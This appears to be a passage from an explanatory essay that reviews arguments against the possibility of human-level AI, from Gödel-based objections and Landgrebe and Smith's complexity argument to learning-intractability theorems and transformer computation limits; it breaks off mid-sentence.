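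Rice's theorem likewise rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the reliability proofs for two of the Riemann proof checkers. Contrary to an earlier paper on containing superintelligence, Fox (2024) also finds that Rice's theorem cannot, in general, establish whether it is possible to decide if a machine has a given trait.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) presents a related but more rigorous argument. It considers an AI that may answer a question or abstain. The AI is *accurate* if it never answers wrongly, *trusted* if people assume it is accurate, and *human-level* if it can solve every case that a human can provably solve. The paper proves that no system can be all three.

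The simplest case is a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will halt. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops at once. An accurate AI cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. People who trust the AI to be accurate can work this out, but the AI can never give that answer.

The theorem is correct, but its definition of human-level is very strict. A single failure disqualifies a system, even on a puzzle built specifically to defeat it. Current language models make errors, so they aren't accurate in the sense the theorem requires. A second AI that trusted the first could give the same proof as the humans, so the gap is between a system and an outside observer. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate humans from all AI.

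### Proof in principle and performance in practice

Turing had already considered the objection from Gödel's theorem in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He pointed out that people also get some questions wrong, and that outwitting one machine is a petty triumph because another machine might answer a question that the first could not: "There would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines." People have similar limits. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but anyone else can see that it is true.

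Lucas replies to Turing that he is asking whether machines and minds are the same, "not discussing whether machines or minds are superior". He argues that one difference, however trivial, is enough to show that they are not the same, and he readily accepts that machines are superior in some respects.

Even if every step of his argument were sound, it would not establish the kind of limit that matters here, because a machine could fail at the one task it rules out and still outperform human experts in medicine, engineering and most of mathematics. The argument concerns what a machine could prove with unlimited time and memory, and that one task is proving a sentence about the machine's own rules. For a large neural network, the sentence would be far too long for any human to read.

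## Is the human brain too complex to be matched by a computer model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but claim that the brain is too complex for anyone to describe with equations good enough to build from, and that a computer can only run what people can describe mathematically. Penrose reached a similar conclusion, but unlike theirs, his argument depends on a physical process that no computer could simulate.

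Smith and his co-author argue that it is impossible for a computer model to match the human brain. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), Smith says that overcoming this barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The press release also reports their view that engineers cannot even build a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow.

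### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. A clock is a logic system. Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, reviewed the book in the journal *Dialectica*, and Simon (2023) lists the seven features that it attributes to complex systems:

- Their parts and boundaries change over time, and new kinds of parts can appear.
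- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and a part's role can change. (In Newton's physics, by contrast, mass and velocity are enough to work out every interaction.)
- Several of the basic forces of physics act at once.
- They are non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over all the states a system could be in does not tell you how one system will behave over time.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
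- The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, treat non-ergodicity as the formal core of the argument. They illustrate it with a gamble from Ole Peters's work. Each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, but the average is about $13,000 because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

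This matters for AI because a learning program adjusts itself to past examples. Standard guarantees of good performance on new examples assume that old and new examples come from the same fixed distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never provides a fixed distribution, so good results in training do not guarantee good results on future cases.

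Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantees, but a program can work well without them. A non-ergodic process can also be very easy to model, as the gamble is completely described by a coin and two multiplications. They say that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then non-ergodicity alone cannot establish their conclusion. They also need the claim that nature has no comparable rules that people or learning programs could find, which is not a theorem.

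### What kind of model would be good enough?

Nobody disputes that partial models of complex systems exist. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather. They consider it impossible for a model of such a system to be both *synoptic* and *adequate*. By their definitions, which Simon (2024) quotes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, engineers can use a synoptic model to build a system or reproduce its behaviour, and the model is adequate if the result meets a given set of requirements. An adequate model can contain errors that make no difference to its purpose, as when a forecast that is two degrees out is used to choose a coat.

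Whether a computer model can match the human brain depends largely on what the model is required to do. A copy of a particular person that makes every choice the person would make has to meet much stricter requirements than a machine that does the person's job better.

Simon finds two arguments that lead from these definitions to the conclusion. The argument from coping is that people cope with complex systems such as markets, weather and social life, but computers cannot cope as people do, because they would need adequate and synoptic models of those systems, which are impossible. The argument from emulation, the book's main focus, is that human-level AI would have to emulate the brain, which is itself a complex system and so cannot be modelled adequately and synoptically.

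Both routes depend on the premise that such models are impossible, and Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book does not prove it. They give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Turing proved his result by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, and their argument contains no such derivation. In Rapaport's view, they show at most that current mathematics is inadequate. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, but Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required, which is a reasonable opinion but much weaker than a proof.

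### Copying one brain or building another

Chaos is the easiest of the seven features to put numbers on. The logistic map is a rule, often used as a toy model of animal populations, that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

next x = r × x × (1 − x), with r = 4

Starting from 0.2, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) gives 0.64, then about 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82, and it never repeats. An error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, so an error of 10^−10, or one part in ten billion, grows to about 10^−10 × 2^33 ≈ 0.86 after 33 steps. That is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, so the prediction is useless. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more steps, because 2^10 ≈ 1,000.

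Yet mathematicians know the map's long-run statistics exactly. For almost every starting number, the share of steps on which the value falls below x approaches (2/π) × arcsin(√x). The map spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. A program that starts from a slightly wrong number will get individual values wrong within a few dozen steps, but its percentages will still be almost exactly right.

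A program can therefore fail to copy one run of a chaotic system and still be a very good example of the same kind of system. Simon applies this distinction to hurricanes and brains. No model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but models can generate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, chaos may prevent anyone from building a copy of you that would always choose as you would. That would be a serious problem for people who hope to live on as software, but it would not prevent AGI, which only has to be another system with human-level intelligence.

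The logistic map is an easy case because its rule never changes and it is ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that a brain has no fixed long-run statistics to reproduce. But Simon's distinction does not depend on fixed statistics. Two people who grow up in different places have different brains and make different choices, yet both are intelligent.

Simon also doubts that intelligence needs the brain's full complexity. It is debatable how chaotic a healthy brain is, and even if it is very chaotic, the chaos may contribute little to thinking. He compares AI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing, but people still made music with them. To show that a machine isn't intelligent, somebody has to show that it differs from us in a way that matters for intelligence.

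Landgrebe and Smith reply to critics that they never demanded a perfect copy. They argue that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot that solves a new problem at the first attempt. This fair correction makes their position more plausible, but it also shifts the argument to what people currently understand, and engineers often build things that they do not fully understand. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers but can fly. Similarly, gradient descent found weights that worked for the networks that proved new theorems in 2026, although nobody had a theory of mathematical insight to give them.

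### Can a digital system be complex?

Simon suggests that even if intelligence did require the seven features, digital systems might have them too. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Similarly, a neural network's weights keep changing during training, the network can get stuck in different places depending on where it started, and small differences can lead to different results.

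Landgrebe and Smith answer that these programs only produce output that resembles the output of a complex system, while the computer running them is still a logic system that follows fixed rules. They are right that resembling a complex system is different from being one, just as a simulated hurricane produces no actual rain. But for cognitive tasks, the output is usually what matters, since a proof from a computer is still a real proof and good advice is just as good when it comes from a logic system.

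A more ambitious objection to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply in their 2026 essay that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that using it would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings they exchange energy with, which nobody could measure. Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it could not predict an open environment.

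The first two answers show that Deutsch's principle offers no practical way to build a mind. The third doesn't rule out a machine exactly as intelligent as a living person, because that person is also one path of a non-ergodic system and can't predict an open environment either.

### How far has brain emulation got?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary might simulate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up.

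Progress with small animals gives some support to both sides. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have mapped all the connections between them. *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Landgrebe and Smith's book, points out that nobody could yet model the worm's behaviour. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combined the wiring with a simulated body could reproduce specific behaviours. A map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, released in 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (2026).

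A wiring map shows how a nervous system is organised but not how it works. In November 2026, the Chinese news site ScienceNet described an attempt to study how a fly's nervous system works using a digital fly. Researchers connected the digital fly's motor neurons to its 96 leg muscles and its sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons that help to steer showed activity similar to that in living flies. When they activated those neurons as it walked forward, it turned.

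Lifelike movement alone would have been poor evidence that the model was right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, but they learned nothing from it about either animal. Online videos of virtual flies playing computer games deserve similar caution. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that one popular demonstration had learned a single music track and could not play others. The sphinx is a warning for neuroscience, but it is rather encouraging for AI because it shows that a machine can produce realistic behaviour without an accurate model of the brain.

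Emulating a human brain is still far out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. Reconstructing neurons in young zebrafish recently cost about $100 each. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that nobody is about to copy a human brain, but these obstacles are practical and some are shrinking. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, far more than the zebrafish work.

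### Do people cope any better?

The argument from coping does not depend on emulation, so it could apply to AI of any design. Simon objects that "cope" has two meanings. It could mean mastering complex systems as well as someone with adequate and synoptic models could, but people don't cope in that sense. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people who can't predict the weather pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. It could also mean getting by with rough rules and approximations, which people do, but computers can use approximations too. Computer models of hurricanes, though flawed, are arguably our best tools for coping with hurricanes.

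Landgrebe and Smith accept that the argument is flawed as Simon states it, but say the argument is his, not theirs. They have a point, since the numbered premises are in his words. Still, their own definition of AGI includes coping with the world's problems about as well as people do. In 2026 they also write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. To rely on that contrast between people and machines, they need to answer Simon's question about how well people really do.

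An adult who handles a strange situation well has decades of experience and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so it is also hard to accept that they do it "without any preparation." People do often learn from very few examples, but this strength is a matter of degree, and tests such as the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 can measure it.

### What the second edition says about language models

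The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, published a few months before ChatGPT, argued that no machine would master human language. One reason was that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. After a few exchanges, there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, and each speaker's intentions can change along the way. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still have a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". They apply the argument to large language models, which they regard as mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They also add a discussion of practical intelligence, or knowing how to do something rather than knowing facts about it, and a chapter on the limits of physics.

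The number of possible conversations is a weak reason for doubt, because people have also heard only a tiny fraction of them. Speakers and language models both have to generalise from the conversations they have encountered, and the question is how well they do it. AI's success against debate champions is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because in a live debate the model has to respond to whatever its opponent says.

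They distrust most evidence of this kind, arguing in a 2026 essay that high benchmark scores often reflect questions that leaked into the training data. Their best example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. However, some of those flaws make models look worse than they are, because the tests reject correct solutions.

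Leaked answers cannot explain the solution of an open problem, because there was no answer to leak. Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail when they meet sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) that were not in their training data. Taken literally, the prediction is false, because the new proofs of 2026 were not in any training data. A more careful version might still be correct. Smith allowed in 2022 that machine learning can outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", and formal mathematics is arguably one. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

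### Applying the three-part test

The argument from emulation does not apply to the leading AI systems, because they are not emulations of brains. It would apply to an attempt to copy a particular person's brain. The worry about changing distributions does apply to real models, since developers train them on past data and then use them in a world that has changed. Models whose weights stay fixed after training are especially exposed to this problem, which is one reason continual learning matters.

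On the second condition, people also learn from the past in a changing world. They may adapt better than today's models in many settings, but to establish a limit on AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no learning program could come to adapt as well. The seven features do not show this.

The third condition is the most problematic. Every model of a complex system is imperfect, but the argument does not establish how imperfect, or why the best possible model should be worse than a person. The only level that Landgrebe and Smith name is that of a crow. Machines passed that level long ago in mathematics, though they may not have done so in finding food in an unfamiliar wood. A limit that leaves machines worse than crows at foraging but better than professors at number theory is not a limit on intelligence in general.

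## Is learning human-like intelligence from data computationally infeasible?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine can match the human mind, but they offer no theorem for this. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) does offer a theorem, to support its claim that finding a program with human-like intelligence by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time. The paper accepts that thinking is a form of computation, so such a program could exist. This is a weaker kind of limit than the halting problem, which no program can solve however long it runs.

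### When is a problem too hard for a computer?

Suppose a host has to choose which of n friends to invite to a party, and the friends make demands such as "invite Ana, invite Ben or leave out Carl". The host has to meet at least one of the three options in each demand. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. Checking a guest list is quick, but there are 2^n possible lists. With 100 friends, a computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

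An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the number of friends multiplies the work by eight for an algorithm that takes n³ steps, while adding a single friend doubles the work for one that takes 2^n steps. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with the guest list.

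A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. Researchers who call a problem intractable usually mean that it is NP-hard.

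NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm is fast on every input to an NP-hard problem, but many inputs may still be easy. For example, the party problem becomes easy when each demand lists only two options. "Invite Ana or Ben" means that if the host leaves out Ana, Ben has to come, which may force another choice. A computer can quickly follow these chains of choices and check whether any of them ends in a contradiction.

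The line between polynomial and exponential time is also only a rough guide to what is practical. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.001^n steps needs only about 22,000 steps when n is 10,000, while a polynomial algorithm that takes n^100 steps needs 10^100 steps even when n is 10, which is far too many to run.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. The engineer receives a number K and a source of examples, D, and has to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies:

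Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, which n bits are enough to describe.
- D produces pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person might do in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is therefore the probability that a random choice would look human.
- δ(n) is how often the engineer has to succeed, and ε(n) is how far the algorithm has to beat random choice. Both can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

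This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours and people might show two of them. A random choice then looks human 12.5% of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², the algorithm only has to choose a human-like behaviour 12.51% of the time.

The engineer also has data without errors or bias, can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and is guaranteed that a program meeting the standard exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real task must be at least as hard.

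Their proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It also starts with a source of examples, each of which pairs a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is the case. That sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The reduction supposes that somebody has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning, and uses it as follows:

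1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and run M on the examples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If no short program can beat chance, M cannot produce one. If a perfect program exists, M should find a program that beats chance in at least some runs. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and it is fast if M is fast. Most experts assume that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for algorithms that use random choices. Under that assumption, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so no fast M can exist.

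Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems which seem human are "decoys". They write that these systems will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations", however much they improve. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because fast methods for building the pieces and joining them would add up to a fast method for building the whole.

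### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that these conclusions do not follow from the theorem, because D has two meanings. In the engineer's task, D is the source of examples of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any source of examples that a fast program could generate, and M has to work for all of them. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have broadly known since the 1980s, but it does not show that human behaviour is a source no fast method can learn from.

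Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see has the regularities of natural images. Guerzhoy compares overlooking this structure to declaring a particular list of party demands intractable because 3-SAT is NP-hard, without checking whether each demand has only two options, which would make the problem tractable.

He also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The proof does not depend on the examples being about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can learn to recognise the objects in them. Neural networks have done that since 2012. A similar substitution would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

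Everyday technology supports Guerzhoy's objection. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language as well as to the whole mind, and the standard they set is performance only slightly better than chance. Yet a phone's next-word suggestions are right far more often than words picked at random from a dictionary, and a large language model does much better than the phone. The theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so no single success refutes it. But language models generally predict better when given longer passages, which would be surprising if human language were one of the hard cases.

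According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only sources that a fast program could generate. This restriction makes the theorem more interesting, because human brains presumably satisfy it. But it still allows sources that produce strings of symbols nobody would ever type. Even if a fast program could generate every human source, and some sources that fast programs could generate are unlearnable, it doesn't follow that the human ones are unlearnable.

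A better way to repair the proof might be to find a human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt a message. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the secret key, but hardly anybody means this by human-like intelligence. The task may become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps. Guerzhoy adds that most known procedures of this kind already exist as computer code, so a learner could find them in its training data.

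He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable needs a fast procedure that provably succeeds. That is a fair demand of people who claim certainty, but a project can succeed without such a guarantee.

### No free lunch

The older no-free-lunch theorem seems to count against any general learning machine. It implies that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases, on average across every possible way the world could be.

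Suppose a learner has to label eight cases "yes" or "no". It has seen the right labels for five of them and has to predict the other three. There are eight possible ways to label those three, and each of the learner's predictions is right in four of them. Across all eight, the learner therefore averages 1.5 correct predictions out of 3, the same as tossing a coin. No learning method can beat this average, because for every labelling in which a pattern continues there is another in which it breaks.

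The theorem is correct, but it averages over far more disordered worlds than orderly ones. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about a billion possible cases, and so about 2^(1 billion) ways to label them yes or no. Fewer than 2^(1 million) programs are shorter than a million bits, so almost none of those labellings can be produced by a program that short. In a typical one of these worlds, a child who burned a hand on one stove would learn nothing about the next. People could not learn there either, so the argument fails the second condition of the three-part test.

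In a world with patterns, some learning methods do better than others. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. This suits photographs, because a cat in the left corner looks much like a cat in the right corner. Such a built-in preference is called an inductive bias. A proof that AI cannot learn human behaviour would have to cover learners whose biases suit human behaviour.

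Structure alone does not guarantee that learning is feasible, however. The hard cases in AI-by-Learning can follow a short rule that is very difficult to find. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, is a short program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output. The theorem's conclusion would apply to human behaviour only if that behaviour contained a good deal of such structure, and van Rooij and colleagues give no evidence that it does.

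### What about children and evolution?

Children appear to learn to behave like people by seeing, over some years, how people behave in different situations, which the theorem supposedly rules out. If learning this from examples were infeasible by every possible method, it would be infeasible by whatever method a child's brain uses.

The cognitive scientists Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024) argue in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* that, because people have limited resources, a theory of the mind is implausible if it requires computations that no efficient procedure could carry out. A theory of the mind has to explain learning, so learning must be feasible in the cases that children actually meet. Adolfi also co-authored the AI-by-Learning paper with van Rooij.

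Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child does not have to search through all possible programs, because it is born with the same kind of brain as the people it learns from. This is probably true, but it implies that the task is feasible with the right inductive bias. The theorem doesn't address whether engineers can find a bias that works as well.

Evolution produced the child's bias, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution didn't have to match a particular target. Whatever survived was kept, and human behaviour happened to be one of the results. Similarly, shuffling a pack of cards always produces some order, but getting one particular order would take about 10^68 shuffles on average. Evolution also took billions of years, so its success is no evidence that the search takes little computation.

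The same reply weakens the theorem as a limit on AI, because developers do not have to match a target either. AGI and ASI are defined by how well a system performs, whereas AI-by-Learning is defined by how closely it resembles people, so even a repaired version of the theorem would limit only how well AI can imitate people. A machine that proved a famous conjecture in a way no human would have thought of could surpass every mathematician and still fail the AI-by-Learning standard. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct proof whether or not it looks human.

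Choosing good actions is also hard in general. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) note in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that the task of selecting a rational action in every possible situation has NP-hard special cases. People and animals manage anyway, presumably because most situations are easier than the worst ones, or because a reasonably good action is enough. A machine could benefit in the same ways.

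### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Claims that a task would take astronomical time depend on assumptions about how hard NP-hard problems are, and AI overturned one of the best-known assumptions in 2026. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is stronger than the belief that P and NP differ. It holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under the hypothesis, better algorithms could at most shrink the exponent by a constant factor.

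On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation by an internal Claude model. Here, o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Both results come with Lean proofs. OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but this bound still refutes the hypothesis. Two other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, according to theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Impagliazzo and Paturi are now among the experts studying OpenAI's proof.

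OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n × log log n / √log n) steps, leaving out a constant in the exponent and a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. When n is 2^100, which is far more variables than any computer could store, the fraction is still about two thirds. The constant slows the algorithm further. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the settings in OpenAI's paper that even the faster version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the demands in the party problem). The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no real input could be large enough for the algorithm to help.

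The result also doesn't provide fast algorithms for other NP-hard problems. Translating the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) into 3-SAT adds so many variables that it wipes out the gain. Computational Complexity explains that the best algorithms for that problem still take roughly 2^n steps, and that the new method would have to be far faster to help with every problem in NP. It is still unknown whether P equals NP.

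The AI-by-Learning theorem also survives, because it depends on NP-hardness and not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But NP-hardness only rules out polynomial time, and it doesn't determine how large a problem must be before solving it becomes infeasible. The hypothesis was a standard way to turn NP-hardness into a definite estimate of running time, and it can no longer be used for that. The episode is also a reminder that the main evidence for many claims of hardness is that clever people have failed to find a fast algorithm. That is good evidence, but it is weaker once machines can search for algorithms too.

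### What would a convincing negative result look like?

A convincing result would have to show that ordinary cases are hard for a task that people care about and already do fairly well, such as designing a drug or running a company. Chip designers routinely run programs that solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, although the problem is NP-hard, because practical cases have structure that the programs can use. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues more broadly that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that people expected if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes have remained secure.

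Some problems are hard in nearly every case, at least for particular methods, which tells us much more than a worst-case result. In *The subset parity learning problem*, some positions in a string of n bits are secretly chosen, and a network is trained to tell whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. Ordinary gradient-based training almost always fails once n is large, because a guess that is wrong about even one position does no better than a coin toss, so the error doesn't show how close the guess is. However, solving simultaneous equations, as in school algebra, finds the secret positions quickly, so a limit on gradient descent is not a limit on a model that can write and run a program.

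The result would also have to rule out good approximations. A delivery company does not need the shortest possible route, and for ordinary distances a fast algorithm guarantees a route at most 50% longer. The AI-by-Learning theorem is impressive in this respect because it rules out even a small improvement on random choice. Its weakness is that it does this for the hardest possible source of examples.

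Cryptography comes closest to having all of these features. Breaking a good code matters a great deal, nearly every key is hard to find, and a key that is almost right is useless. But cryptographers design codes to defeat people as well as machines, so a machine that cannot break them has not fallen short of human intelligence. To limit AI in particular, the task would have to be one that people can do, and the proof would have to explain why people can do it but a machine with the same information cannot.

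## What can today's neural networks not compute or learn?

A code that neither people nor machines can break is no evidence that machines fall short of people. Other critics point to things that people can do and neural networks supposedly cannot. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, small mistakes may multiply over a long task, and training a network on something new tends to erase what it learned before. These problems are all real, but some affect more of the current paradigm than others.

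### How many steps fit into one pass?

Suppose five cups hide balls A, B, C, D and E, in that order. Someone swaps the balls under cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap 1 and 3: C B A D E
- Swap 3 and 5: C B E D A
- Swap 4 and 2: C D E B A

Each line depends on the one before it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that many ordinary tasks have the same structure, such as following the pieces in a chess game, tracking the values of a program's variables, or remembering who holds which coin in a story. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more shuffled objects is as hard as any task in this family, because the others can be translated into it.

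A transformer reads the whole list of swaps at once. In each layer, every position can collect information from earlier positions, but only what the layer below has already computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many updates can build on one another. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a longer list makes the computation wider but not deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a circuit of constant depth can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass, provided the transformer rounds its numbers to a realistic precision. Each gate in the circuit switches on if at least (or at most) a set number of its inputs are on. Most experts believe that no circuit of this kind can track the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long list of swaps, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer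 can do so in one pass, whatever its weights.

Some tasks that seem to require working step by step have shortcuts. If a light starts off, you can tell whether it is on after many flips of the switch by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd. Tracking the order of up to four objects through repeated shuffles also has shortcuts, though more complicated ones, but nobody has found one for five objects.

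Transformers have this weakness because they process all positions at once. This is also their main advantage, because it lets developers train them quickly on many chips. Older recurrent networks read one word at a time and update an internal state as they go, so their training is harder to spread across many chips. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that a simple recurrent network learned to follow the swaps with a single layer. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models, a newer design that appears to keep a running state, also have these limits.

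The theorem applies only to inputs above a certain length, which it does not specify. He and colleagues measured this limit in small transformers trained to track five shuffled objects. In one pass, a network with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. A network can follow more shuffles than it has layers because it can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Combining 1,024 shuffles this way takes only ten rounds.

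By that arithmetic, a large language model has more than enough layers for any list of swaps a person is likely to give it. But when He and colleagues described the same task in words to Qwen3-32B, a freely available model with 64 layers, and made it answer immediately, it was right at most 3% of the time on four shuffles. Random guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. In practice, the method a model learns in training can limit a single pass long before the theorem does.

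### Looking up one fact to find another

Another well-known result concerns a task that seems even easier. A prompt lists everyone's mother and every woman's job, then asks what John's mother does for a living. The model has to look up the mother first and the job second. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably if

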